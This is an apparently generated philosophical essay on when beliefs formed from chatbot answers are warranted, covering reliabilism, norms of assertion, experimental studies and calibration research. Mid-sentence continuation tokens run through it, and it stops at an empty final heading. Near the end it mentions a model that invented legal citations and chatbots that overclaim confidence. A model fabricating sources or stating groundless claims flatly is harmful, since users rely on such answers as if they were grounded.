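In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg (2012) distinguishes testimony-based beliefs, which people form by relying on another speaker's testimony, from instrument-based beliefs, which they form by relying on an instrument's read-out.

Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* explains the central claim of Goldberg's earlier book that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the mental processes behind the speaker's testimony. Suppose a librarian confuses two libraries but happens to give a visitor the right year. The visitor listened carefully and had good reason to trust her. If Goldberg is right, her confusion is part of the process that produced his belief, so the belief has less support than he thinks.

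Goldberg does not extend this claim to instruments such as clocks. He argues that a crucial assumption behind it fails for them, and that relying on another epistemic agent seems distinctive in this respect. When someone checks the time, we assess how she looks at the clock and reads it. The clock's condition is part of her surroundings and affects her reliability much as the lighting does. If a chatbot is like a clock, the user's warrant depends on how she chose it, what she asked and what she knows about its record, and there is no second thinker whose care we would also have to assess.

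Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know about an instrument to learn from it. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, compares three accounts. Keith Lehrer's is the most demanding. To know something through a microscope, a person must accept that the microscope and the theory behind it are trustworthy, and she must be able to answer objections. Ernest Sosa holds that we can trust our senses by default but need a reason to trust an instrument, which we get by using it repeatedly and finding it right. Alan Millar thinks people can also rely on an ability to recognise what an indicator shows. A driver can see from the gauge that her tank is half full, because the fuel causes the needle to stand where it does.

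Few chatbot users could meet Lehrer's demand, and they can meet Sosa's only for the kinds of questions on which they have checked the chatbot's answers. Millar's account is even harder to apply, because fuel moves the needle of a fuel gauge, but there may be no comparable causal chain from the opening of the library to the chatbot's answer "1908".

Freiman finds all three accounts unsuitable for chatbots. In his view, they assess the device and the user's senses but neglect the proposition she comes to believe, and they overlook how much she depends on other people and technology. Accounts of testimony do consider the proposition, but they assume a human source. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from non-human sources that deliver content in natural language.

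His complaint about content seems overstated. Someone who sees the green light on a phone charger believes that the battery is full, and we can ask whether that is true. But sentences strain the comparison with instruments. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can state the range within which it is accurate. A chatbot produces sentences about drug doses, libraries and the French Revolution, and no single accuracy figure covers them all. It may also give no sign that a question is beyond its range. A fever thermometer in boiling water shows an error message or stops at the top of its scale, whereas a chatbot with no information about a library can give a year that looks no different from a correct one.

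"Technology-based belief" is a useful name for this mixed case, but the category doesn't tell us when such a belief is warranted.

### One dose and several error rates

A natural answer is process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, quotes his statement of it. Whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. As a rough formula:

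reliability of a process = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

Perception and memory generally have a high ratio, while wishful thinking has a low one. The believer doesn't need to know the ratio or be able to defend the process.

This fits the instrument view well. It can favour the misprinted "1917" over the lucky "1911" without supposing that the chatbot has beliefs.

The difficulty is that every belief results from a process of many kinds at once, each with its own ratio. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in 1998. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a drug that few patients take. It gives a figure, and she believes it. Suppose also that testers have checked 10,000 of the model's answers, with these imaginary results:

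| Kind of answer | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model's answers | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Its medical answers | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Its answers on rare drugs | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The answer about the dose belongs to all three kinds. If a justified belief has to come from a process that is right at least nine times in ten, the nurse's belief is justified under the first row and unjustified under the other two, even though the nurse, the chatbot and the figure on the screen are the same in all three.

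One reason to choose the narrowest row is that few texts discuss rare drugs, so a model has less to learn from and we should expect more errors there. But if a narrower kind were always better, we would have to keep narrowing, to answers about this drug, then to answers about its maximum dose, and finally to this one answer. That last kind has a single member, so its error rate is 0 percent if the figure is right and 100 percent if it is wrong. Every true answer, even a lucky guess, would then come from a perfectly reliable process, and warrant would be no different from truth.

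So a reliabilist needs a principled way to decide how finely to group answers. One sensible policy is to separate them only when the system produces them in relevantly different ways. Under this policy, it matters whether the chatbot copied the dose from a current drug reference or produced it without any source, but not which day the nurse asked. It also explains why the two "1911" replies differ in warrant although they look the same. However, the policy can make the relevant error rate hard for a user to discover, and people may still disagree about which differences are relevant.

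The generality problem affects ordinary instruments too, but a thermometer's manual largely deals with it by stating the thermometer's accuracy within a given range. No manual does this for everything people ask a chatbot. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that users have to check for expertise model by model and subject by subject. Even if a user correctly regards one model as an expert on organic chemistry, she can't assume it is an expert on algebraic combinatorics, or that another model is an expert on either.

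### Knowledge from a source that has none

Some philosophers would say that even a very reliable chatbot can't give its users knowledge, because it has none to give. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, examines the principles behind this thought. A closure principle says that knowledge extends from premises to the conclusions that a person competently deduces from them. Counter-closure principles work backwards:

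- Inference: if someone believes *q* solely because she competently inferred it from *p*, and she knows *q*, then she knows *p*.
- Testimony: if a hearer believes *p* solely on a speaker's testimony, and the hearer knows *p*, then the speaker knows *p*.

The word "solely" excludes people who have other evidence. Lackey's example of the creationist teacher seems to refute the second principle of the transmission view.

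Baggio argues that the first principle fails too, using an example from Ted Warfield. A man with a meeting at seven looks at his expensive watch, reads exactly 2:58 and concludes that he isn't late. The time is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he doesn't know it, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

Other false premises do prevent knowledge. Suppose you conclude that someone in your class owns a Ford because you think your classmate Nogot does. He doesn't, but another classmate, Havit, does. Your conclusion is true, but it isn't knowledge. Baggio explains the difference by asking what reasons you would have left if you discovered your mistake. The man with the watch could still rely on the fact that it's about 2:58, which is enough to show that he has plenty of time. In the Ford case, you would have no other reason to think that a classmate owned one.

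The same test applies to mistaken dates. Suppose a user reads "1917" and infers that the library is older than her school, which opened in 1960. If the date came from a register whose misprints rarely move a date by more than a few years, she may well know that the library is older. If the chatbot guessed the date, she can't rely on it even as an approximation.

Baggio argues against the principle about testimony by comparing Lackey's teacher with HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical system that has no beliefs. A patient, Tom, has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years. HealthBot-X outputs a possible diagnosis of stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and a recommendation for an antibody test. Tom's doctors form a belief about his condition solely from these outputs and later confirm the diagnosis.

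One might object that the doctors learned the diagnosis from the test. Baggio replies that they would probably not have thought of the test without the system, and that they gained an initial understanding of Tom's condition before the result came. This shows that the system was important, but not that the doctors knew the diagnosis from it alone. Before the test, they seem to have had only a hypothesis worth investigating, which a detective can also get from an anonymous letter.

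Baggio's other example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It is a better example of new knowledge, because it predicted some structures that biologists had long failed to determine. These predictions also challenge the weaker principle that only the first testifier in a chain of testimony must know what is asserted, but AlphaFold looks more like an instrument than a testifier.

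An advantage of the instrument view is that it allows a user to learn something from a chatbot that doesn't know it, as a nurse learns a patient's temperature from a thermometer. If chatbots don't testify, the counter-closure principle for testimony doesn't apply to them, whether or not it is true. The counter-closure principle for inference, which requires that the premises be known, might apply, but a user can satisfy it. She can reason from "The chatbot gave 1911" and "Its answers to questions like this are reliable", provided she knows both.

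But the second premise must be more than a favourable statistic. If the user knows only that 95 answers in 100 are right, she is like Williamson's acquaintance, who knew only how many lottery tickets there were. She can say that the library probably opened in 1911, but perhaps not that it did. A nurse with a working thermometer has more than good odds, because the reading depends on the patient's temperature. To know the date in the same way, the user needs an answer that depends on when the library opened.

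### Reliability without reflection

Hila accepts that models can transmit information reliably, but argues that they lack reflective justification. This argument draws on Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. On Hila's reading, animal knowledge comes from reliable processes, while reflective knowledge also requires an awareness of why one's way of forming beliefs is reliable. For example, someone may believe that infinities come in different sizes because she trusts mathematicians or because she has followed the proof. She has access to the reasons that show it is true only if she has followed the proof.

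Hila credits models with something like animal knowledge. But models have no access to the reasons that support their outputs, and they learn from samples that people control. According to Hila, they therefore transmit what people have already justified and reproduce people's errors just as readily.

Hila allows that users may believe things they can't prove. A commuter can cross a bridge without knowing any engineering, and the engineer can use an equation she has never derived. But what Hila calls collective justification requires people to apply the reflective standard in their own fields and to keep evaluating the sources they use elsewhere. The worry is that reliable chatbots will discourage people from doing this. An engineer who accepts a chatbot's correct calculation without understanding it gets the right result, but no longer checks it on the commuter's behalf.

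Models can sometimes supply more than reliability. If a chatbot prints a sound proof of Pythagoras's theorem, a reader can check each step and acquire reflective knowledge without relying on the chatbot, whether or not anything in the chatbot understands the proof. It can't do the same for the library's opening date. Nobody can work out the year by reasoning alone, so the most useful thing the chatbot can do is direct her to a document.

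Hila's view that models can't evaluate evidence also applies better to a model working only from its training than to a system that can open the library's history and compare it with another record. But such a system could find that two records agree without understanding why either deserves trust.

A reliabilist would question why anyone needs reflective justification. She could appeal to entitlement, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains, is often taken to depend on facts that the believer need not be able to recognise. A user might then be warranted in believing a chatbot without being able to give reasons.

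### A default right to believe

People usually need some reason to trust an unfamiliar instrument, but Burge's work suggests that they may not need one to trust a chatbot. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) examines Burge's Acceptance Principle, which says that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible proposition presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. The principle doesn't require the presenter to be human. "The library opened in 1911" is intelligible and has the form of a statement of fact, so the principle seems to cover it even when it comes from a chatbot.

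Whether it does depends on why the principle holds. Burge argues that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because meaningful language presupposes a system that has beliefs and intentions and uses reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* treats his 1998 paper on computer proof as an extension of his work on testimony. In the best-known computer proof, completed in 1976, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem with a program that checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. On Burge's approach, a mathematician can accept such a result without first studying the machine empirically, because the message is intelligible and its source is indirectly rational, since people designed the program to carry out their reasoning.

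A language model's sentences, like a proof program's output, depend on rational beings, including everyone who wrote the texts the model learned from. But a proof program's designers intend each step to preserve truth, whereas a language model can combine phrases from many careful authors into a date that none of them gave. So if a model produces an intelligible sentence dating a library, the sentence is good evidence that rational beings contributed to it, but much weaker evidence that any of them had grounds for the date.

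Graham grants the Acceptance Principle but argues that Burge fails to derive it from the nature of reason. The alternative is that people's statements are mostly true because of contingent facts about human social life. If so, a default right to believe people would not automatically extend to a chatbot.

Burge's account of entitlement also requires that a person's capacity for forming beliefs is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be the conditions that explain how the capacity arose, and people acquired their capacity to understand speech among human speakers. A person who leaves normal conditions can keep her entitlement if she has no reason to think she has left them. So someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person may be entitled to believe what it says, just as she may be entitled to believe a skilled liar. A user who knows she is typing to a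 program has reason to think she has left normal conditions. This may not apply to children who learn to talk partly with chatbots, since chatbots would be among the conditions in which their capacity developed.

Even if users have a default right to believe chatbots, they may have evidence that defeats it. A nurse who learns that a model gets 40 percent of questions about rare drugs wrong can no longer just accept the dose it gives for one, even though nobody has shown her that the dose is wrong. The generality problem returns here, because an overall error rate of 5 percent would worry her much less. A user who knows only the overall rate may not realise that she has strong reason to doubt an answer about a rare drug.

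Fluent style is a less obvious defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of a presumptive right to believe, including Goldberg and David Henderson, require hearers to watch for defeaters. People who don't know something often hesitate or become vague, and a listener can notice this. But a chatbot can write as smoothly about a library on which it has no information as about one whose history it has just retrieved. Its fluency removes that clue without being evidence that the date is wrong, so a user who finds nothing suspicious in the answer has learned very little.

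DuVall argues that immediate, automatic trust in models is unjustified on the leading accounts of testimony. This seems right for questions like the one about the rare drug. When the question is about the capital of France, an experienced user probably has enough evidence to believe the answer without a default right to trust the model.

### Explanations and challenges

The main weakness of the instrument view is that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, appears to explain, defend and reconsider its answers. Someone who treats it purely as an instrument may ignore much of the help it offers.

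A defender can reply that each explanation is another reading. If the nurse asks where the dose came from, she needs a reason to think the chatbot's explanations are reliable too, and asking it to confirm the dose is rather like looking at the same thermometer twice. DuVall adds that when a human expert answers an objection well, her audience has some evidence of her expertise, because she would probably not offer a reply she couldn't stand behind. But a model can reply to almost any objection, so the nurse learns little from the fact that it replied.

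This defence works for bare assurances but less well for reasons that someone can check. If the chatbot names a drug reference, the nurse can open it. If she adds that the patient has kidney disease, and the chatbot lowers the dose and explains why, a pharmacist can judge the explanation on its merits. Some instruments, such as those with a low-battery light, offer help of this kind, but only for faults their makers anticipated.

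Such exchanges also make Goldberg's contrast harder to defend. If a chatbot's processing takes account of the patient's kidney disease, it seems arbitrary to treat that processing as part of the nurse's surroundings while counting a pharmacist's reasoning as part of how the nurse formed her belief. Goldberg could answer that the pharmacist is an epistemic agent, and Freiman quotes his view that only such agents are open to "full-blooded normative assessment". That is a reason to criticise a pharmacist, but not a program, for carelessness, but it is less clear why it should affect how well either source supports the nurse's belief about the dose.

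The way a user questions a chatbot can also change how accurate it is. A nurse's hope that her patient has no fever doesn't affect the thermometer's reading. But if she asks a chatbot, "The maximum is 40 milligrams, isn't it?", her suggestion becomes part of the text that the model continues, and it may affect the answer. If she later objects, the chatbot might correct a mistake or abandon a correct figure. The relevant error rate therefore depends on both the model and how it is questioned, so the nurse has to consider how she asked when judging how far to rely on the answer.

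## Whether a norm of warrant can apply to a speaker that is not an agent

A nurse who decides not to rely on a chatbot's figure for a dose has found fault with the answer. She can do this without thinking that the chatbot did something it should not have done, just as she can distrust a faulty thermometer without blaming it. People who accuse chatbots of asserting without grounds often seem to mean that the chatbot did something wrong as well, and sceptics reply that a program can't break a rule for speakers. The two sides may partly misunderstand each other, because philosophers use the word "norm" for several different things.

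### Rules for speakers and standards for products

*Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion* (Ichikawa 2024) discusses a book in which Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion distinguish two kinds of norm. Prescriptive norms, such as the knowledge norm and its usual rivals, determine whether a speaker may assert something, while evaluative norms determine whether an assertion is good. On Kelp and Simion's evaluative norm, an assertion is epistemically good if and only if it is disposed to give hearers knowledge of what it states, when it functions normally in normal conditions.

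An evaluative norm can apply to something that isn't an agent. A sweater is good if it keeps its wearer warm, even though it can't follow instructions. A stopped clock is a bad clock even when it happens to show the right time. Ichikawa uses the example of a warm but ugly sweater to show that a thing with several functions can be good in one respect and bad in another. He thinks assertion has many functions, including giving people true beliefs and giving them knowledge. If so, a chatbot's lucky guess that a library opened in 1911 is good as a source of true belief but bad as a source of knowledge.

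Prescriptive norms are harder to apply to a program. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham 2023) discusses the rules that a community enforces. People learn these rules as they grow up, are guided by them, and praise or blame one another accordingly. All this presupposes someone who can take a rule into account and answer for breaking it. Greenberg explains bad assertions by general norms on action, so on his view, too, an assertion can be criticised only if someone has acted.

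Some norms regulate an activity that would exist without them, as speed limits regulate driving. Williamson thinks the knowledge norm is constitutive, meaning that it helps define assertion. Kelp and Simion disagree. (They also use "regulative" in a different sense, for what Ichikawa's title calls prescriptive norms.) If Williamson is right and the norm can't bind a chatbot, the chatbot's outputs are not assertions, and the norm can't be used to judge them.

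It is less clear that a defining rule needs an agent. If a chess program moves its bishop along a row, the move is illegal, although few people would call the program an agent. A cat that pushes the bishop makes no illegal move, because nobody entered the cat in the game. A company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers has arguably entered it in the practice of asserting. The rules about bishops concern the board, not the player's mind. A truth norm could bind a program in the same way, since it requires only that the claim be true. But the knowledge norm requires the speaker to know what it asserts, so a program that can't know anything would break it with every assertion.

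Kelp and Simion try to derive the prescriptive norm from the evaluative one. They think it makes sense to regulate an activity under three conditions:

- It matters that the activity fulfils its function reliably.
- There are more and less reliable ways of carrying it out.
- The people who carry it out are averse to criticism.

Using a chatbot to answer questions meets the first two conditions. The program doesn't meet the third, but the people who build and sell it do. So if the argument works, it supports a rule for those people and not for the program.

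Ichikawa doubts that the argument supports one rule in particular. He measures the reliability of assertion as the share of assertions that give hearers knowledge. If 700 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers give users knowledge, its reliability is 70 percent. Withholding 200 answers for which it had no grounds would raise its reliability to 87.5 percent. But withholding 100 answers that told users what they already knew would also raise it, to about 78 percent. So the argument supports a rule against telling people what they already know as well as one against groundless claims.

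This is a problem for anyone looking for the single norm of assertion, but not for someone assessing chatbots. As Ichikawa points out, the card game Uno requires players to match the top card and to call out "uno" before they are down to their last card, and these rules don't compete. Similarly, a tester can require answers to be true and to have grounds.

### Who would have to comply

A prescriptive norm of warrant could bind at least four parties, and it would ask something different of each.

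| Who is bound | What compliance would require |
|---|---|
| The model | Stating a claim flatly only when it has adequate grounds, and partly because it has them |
| The developer | Training and testing the model so that its claims do not outrun its grounds |
| The company that deploys it | Giving it suitable sources, limiting the questions it handles, and telling users how it gets its answers |
| The person who repeats the claim | Checking the grounds herself, or reporting only what the chatbot gave |

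The model's row is the only one in which the norm directly governs a particular answer and applies to the party producing it, but it is also the most doubtful. A thermostat conforms to the rule "switch on below 18 degrees" without following it, and a model that developers have trained to abstain when it lacks a source might be no different. Many chatbots also work from written instructions at the start of the text that the model continues. If the company adds "Do not give dates you cannot source", and the chatbot then stops giving such dates, its behaviour depends on the rule's content. That is closer to following a rule than anything a thermostat does, though it doesn't make the chatbot answerable for a breach.

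The developer and the company can clearly follow rules, but their rules are not about asserting. Their duties are like a dairy's duty to keep milk cold. A dairy can take every reasonable care and still sell sour milk, or be careless and sell good milk, so whether the milk is sour is a separate question from whether the dairy did its duty. We need a standard for judging milk before we can say what the dairy's duty is for. Similarly, the duties of developers and companies presuppose a standard for judging answers.

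A norm of warrant applies most easily to a person who repeats a model's claim, since she is an ordinary speaker. But if the norm binds only her, it does not cover cases where a user acts on the model's answer without telling anyone.

### One answer under four norms

An example in *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the usual norms depend on a speaker's mind. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and its answer was yes. Its other answers were that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together seem to imply that platypuses aren't mammals. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, they got a definition of mammals, a list of the features that platypuses share with them, and a statement that platypuses lack some typical ones.

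| Norm | Verdict on "Platypuses are mammals" | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Permitted | Only whether platypuses are mammals |
| Belief | Permitted if high confidence is enough for belief; forbidden if a belief must also fit the model's other answers | Whether the model has beliefs, and what a belief is |
| Knowledge | Permitted if a correct explanation can turn a true belief into knowledge; forbidden if knowledge also requires consistency | Whether the model can know anything, and what knowledge is |
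| Reasonable-belief | Permitted if the information available to the model supports the answer and helps to explain why it gave it | Whether it can be reasonable for something to believe a claim if it may have no beliefs |

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model knows platypuses are mammals on a definition that requires justification, but not on one that requires the speaker to accept everything that follows from the claim and nothing that conflicts with it. The conflict may only be apparent, because "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a fair generalisation, and a person who said it could usually still claim to know that platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues allow for this with a more practical definition, which requires only that related predictions are mostly correct, and the model meets it.

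If models have no beliefs and know nothing, the belief and knowledge norms forbid every answer, even a date that a chatbot has just copied from a library's own history. These norms therefore can't help anyone choose between answers. The truth norm still distinguishes true answers from false ones, but a lucky guess fully satisfies it.

Of the norms of warrant, Lackey's reasonable-belief norm is the easiest to adapt to a speaker that is not an agent. It doesn't require speakers to believe what they say, so it permits the creationist teacher's lesson on evolution. We could reword it to require that the information behind an answer make it reasonable for someone to believe the claim. Lackey also requires speakers to assert a claim partly because it is reasonable to believe, and we could replace this with a requirement that the answer depend on the information. Neither condition mentions the model's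 beliefs. But the rewording turns Lackey's rule for speakers into a standard for answers, and a model whose answer falls short of it has not thereby done wrong.

Someone could avoid this difficulty by showing that models have knowledge, but specialists disagree about whether they do. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

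| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The sample is small, and respondents were judging the models of 2024. Still, the difference between the two rows suggests that many philosophers who deny that present models know anything don't think machines are incapable of knowledge by definition. Only 22 percent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, though some may have been thinking of animals. The respondents also disagreed about what knowledge is. The most popular definition, on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, had the support of 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists. Anyone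 who judges a chatbot's answer by the knowledge norm therefore has to take a position on two open questions, whether machines can know things and what knowledge is.

### What people expect of human speakers

Which norm people apply to assertions is an open question even when the speaker is human. *The norm of assertion* (Kneer, 2018) reports four experiments on this. In the first, 337 Americans read about June, whose friend asks her the time on the phone. She looks at a station clock and concludes that it is 5:30. Participants judged whether she should say so, or whether saying so would be permitted or appropriate. The clock works in one version of the story, stopped weeks ago but happens to be right in another, and is stopped and wrong in a third.

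When the stopped clock was right by luck, 34 percent of participants thought June knew the time, but 93 percent thought it appropriate or permissible for her to say it was 5:30. When the clock was wrong, 85 percent still thought she could say it, although only 1 percent thought it was 5:30. Kneer found much the same with 350 people and a story about a friend's car. In a third experiment, 297 people rated claims about yoghurt in a fridge on a seven-point scale. The speaker's apparent justification explained their ratings of what she could say, but truth, knowledge and whether she deserved reproach did not.

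The fourth experiment, with 149 people, tested whether belief alone is enough. An elderly woman asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93 percent of participants accepted his statement. When he only had a hunch, 16 percent did, although 85 percent agreed that he believed it. Participants weren't told whether gate 24 was right, so most evidently thought they could judge his answer without knowing, just as an examiner can judge a chatbot's grounds without checking the date.

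John Turri had earlier found the opposite for false claims. In his 2013 study, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks if she has a 1990 Rolex, which the inventory wrongly lists. More than 80 percent of participants said that she should not tell him she has one. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann suspected that the problem was the word "should", which can refer to what a rule requires or to what would achieve a person's aims. They repeated the experiment with 202 people, and most of those who said Maria shouldn't claim to own the watch explained that she would fail to tell the truth, not that she would break a rule. When they instead asked 200 people what Maria should have said, after she had already answered, most gave the opposite answer.

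In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri replied that Kneer's wording had created the gap between what people may say and what they know. Kneer had let participants answer yes or no on whether someone should say something, but had made them choose between "really knows" and "merely believes" on the knowledge question. Turri gave the story about the car to 201 people and varied the options for both questions together. He analysed the answers of the 185 who correctly answered a question about whether the claim was true.

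The table gives the share of people in each study who accepted a reasonable but false claim.

| Study | Question | Accepted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Turri, 2013 | Should Maria say it? | Under 20% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann, 2021 | Should Maria say it? | 11% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann, 2021 | Should Maria have said it? | 77.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel, 2019 | Is Maria permitted to say it? | 77% |
| Kneer, station clock | Should June say it? | 65% |
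| Kneer, station clock | Is it appropriate or permitted? | 85% |
| Turri, reply | "Should" or "should not" | 93% |
| Turri, reply | "Actually should" or "only thinks he should" | 22% |

Turri is right that the options matter. With the plain options, 60 percent said the speaker knew the false claim, compared with only 2 percent with the contrasting ones, so judgements about assertion and knowledge changed together. But his result gives little support to the truth norm, because the people in his analysis had correctly said that the claim was false, and 93 percent of those given the plain options still thought the speaker should make it. Turri doesn't defend a rule without exceptions. He compares the knowledge norm to the rule that people should give to charity, which nobody breaks just by giving nothing on a particular day.

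Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that participants were excusing the speakers rather than approving of what they said. People do sometimes confuse the two. When Turri and Peter Blouw described a driver who was speeding only because a mechanic had botched her speedometer, about half of participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect. When participants could say that she broke the rule inadvertently, well over 90 percent did. Marsili and Wiegmann offered a similar option to the 155 people who had accepted Maria's false statement, and 139 of them still said that she had broken no rule. In a reworded version, about a quarter chose the excuse.

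Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, conclude from such results that people's judgements favour a justification rule. They cite a 2021 study by Kneer that found the same pattern in the United States, Germany and Japan, and work by Pozzi and Mazzarella on reputation. In that work, confident speakers lost credibility for true claims made without good grounds, but not for false claims made with good grounds. The case for a justification rule seems fairly strong as an account of what a speaker may say, but weaker as an account of what she should say.

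Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that speakers often need very little evidence for what they assert. Suppose a game-show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, and the host tells her to guess. She says, "The war started in 1760", and this seems a perfectly good thing to say. Carlos's claim about the gate was also a hunch, but it doesn't seem acceptable. A natural explanation is that the host knew the contestant was guessing, whereas the woman at the airport had no idea that Carlos was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* reports that several philosophers think the standard varies with context in some such way. A chatbot user usually can't tell whether a flat answer is a guess, so she is more often in the position of the woman at the airport.

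All the speakers in these stories are people, so the results don't show how anyone would judge a program in their place. The results also raise a difficulty for applying a norm of warrant to a program. Graham suggests that the best assertions express knowledge, while permissible ones require less. Kneer and Marsili similarly treat truth as a standard for whether an assertion succeeds, not for whether the speaker may make it. Justification then bears on whether the speaker may make it. If nobody can give a model permission or withhold it, perhaps a tester can assess only whether its assertions succeed, and should just mark them true or false.

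One reply is that we already judge some things that aren't agents by whether their outputs depend on the facts, separately from whether a given output is correct. Nobody gives the station clock permission to show 5:30, and its reading is a success when it happens to be right, but it is still a bad clock because it would have shown 5:30 at any other hour. A chatbot that would have answered "1911" whatever year the library opened has the same fault. A chatbot that copies a misprinted date is more like June, who relied on something that is usually dependable.

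### Standards made for machines

*The Polite Liar* proposes a standard of this evaluative kind. One of its examples is a chatbot that tells a customer to expect a parcel in three to five business days, although it has no access to any shipping records. The paper treats the reply as an unjustified assertion without claiming that the chatbot has beliefs or intentions. What matters is whether the force of the statement matches the evidence available to the system. The paper expresses this as a ratio:

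Φ = expected confidence ÷ expected evidential support

Confidence means how firmly the text states a claim, which a tester could estimate from hedges and qualifiers. The tester might measure evidential support by the claim's overlap with retrieved sources or by how likely the claim is given a body of verified text. A Φ near 1 means that confidence matches support. A much higher value indicates overclaiming, and a much lower one indicates too much hedging. If a tester scored the parcel reply at 0.9 for confidence and 0.1 for support, its Φ would be 9.

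The proposal differs from calibration, which is agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70 percent in each of 50 answers, and 35 are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated on these answers, but if it prints "The answer is X" every time, its users cannot see the doubt. Under Φ, this would count against the model, which seems right, since users rely on the sentence rather than the internal confidence.

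If a tester averages over many answers before dividing, a model that overclaims on half its answers and hedges needlessly on the rest can score a perfect 1. Calculating Φ for each answer separately would fix this, but the measure of support is a more serious problem. A popular misconception can score well for likelihood because so many texts repeat it. Overlap with a source shows that evidence exists, but not that the answer depended on it. The paper acknowledges that measuring support is an unsolved problem and offers Φ as a guide to what training should aim for. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it leaves the difficult part, the notion of warrant, almost entirely unexplained.

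*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a ground that can be exhibited for each claim and doesn't accept reliability as enough. This is attractive because a good overall record doesn't separate a lucky "1911" from a well-sourced one, and only the well-sourced one has a page the user can open.

The most natural objection is that people rarely meet this standard. Most of us can flatly state that Paris is the capital of France without being able to cite any particular ground for it, and on Burge's view a person can be entitled to a belief without being able to give reasons. The standard would require even a model that is almost never wrong about capitals to hedge or look up a document before naming one, which seems excessive. A defender can reply that searching is easy for a machine, and that a stricter rule is reasonable for a source that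 can't be held accountable for its claims. This reply is persuasive for claims about drug doses and court decisions, but much less so for well-known facts such as capitals.

A model can also produce a ground for a claim without having one. In the Avianca case, for example, lawyers filed texts that a model had invented. A certificate is useful only if someone can check it against a source that the model did not write.

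## Whether models are indifferent to truth

Whether a chatbot's answer is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense depends on what the system was responding to when it produced the answer. This is partly an empirical question, because researchers can compare what goes on inside a model with the text it prints. They could find any of three things:

- No signal: nothing inside the model differs reliably between true statements and false ones.
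- An ignored signal: something inside the model does differ, but its statements don't depend on it.
- A followed signal: the model tends to state what its internal signal marks as true.

A model is functionally indifferent to truth, whether or not it has attitudes, if it has no signal of whether a claim is true or if that signal doesn't affect what it states. A model whose statements follow its signal isn't indifferent, although its answers can still be false or lack grounds. The same model may be indifferent on some kinds of question and not on others.

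### Confidence and calibration

One way to look for a signal is to check whether a model is more confident when it is right. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in 60 of its answers and 50 percent confident in another 40. If 54 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right, the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. If only 42 of the 60 are right, its confidence in those answers is 20 percentage points too high.

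A model can be calibrated even if its confidence is not a signal of truth. The calibrated model got 74 of its 100 answers right. If it had attached a confidence of 74 percent to every answer, it would still have been perfectly calibrated, but we couldn't have used its confidence to tell which 26 answers were wrong. Confidence is a signal of truth only if it is higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones.

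Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, or they can read it from the probability the model gives to a particular answer. Later researchers cite a 2022 paper on the subject by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as a precedent for reading a model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compares several such estimates. The largest models were the best calibrated, and models with more than a billion parameters generally had a calibration error of 0.1 or less on their best estimate. Google's newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family.

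The confidence that models state in words is less dependable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports a suitably low confidence. Two models beat the human tester, though one tester is a weak standard of comparison.

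These results are evidence that models have some signal of whether their answers are right, since a model without one could be more confident in its right answers only by luck. They also suggest that a model's words can be a poor guide to any signal it has. Because training also shapes the confidence a model states, researchers look for the signal directly as well.

### Looking inside the model

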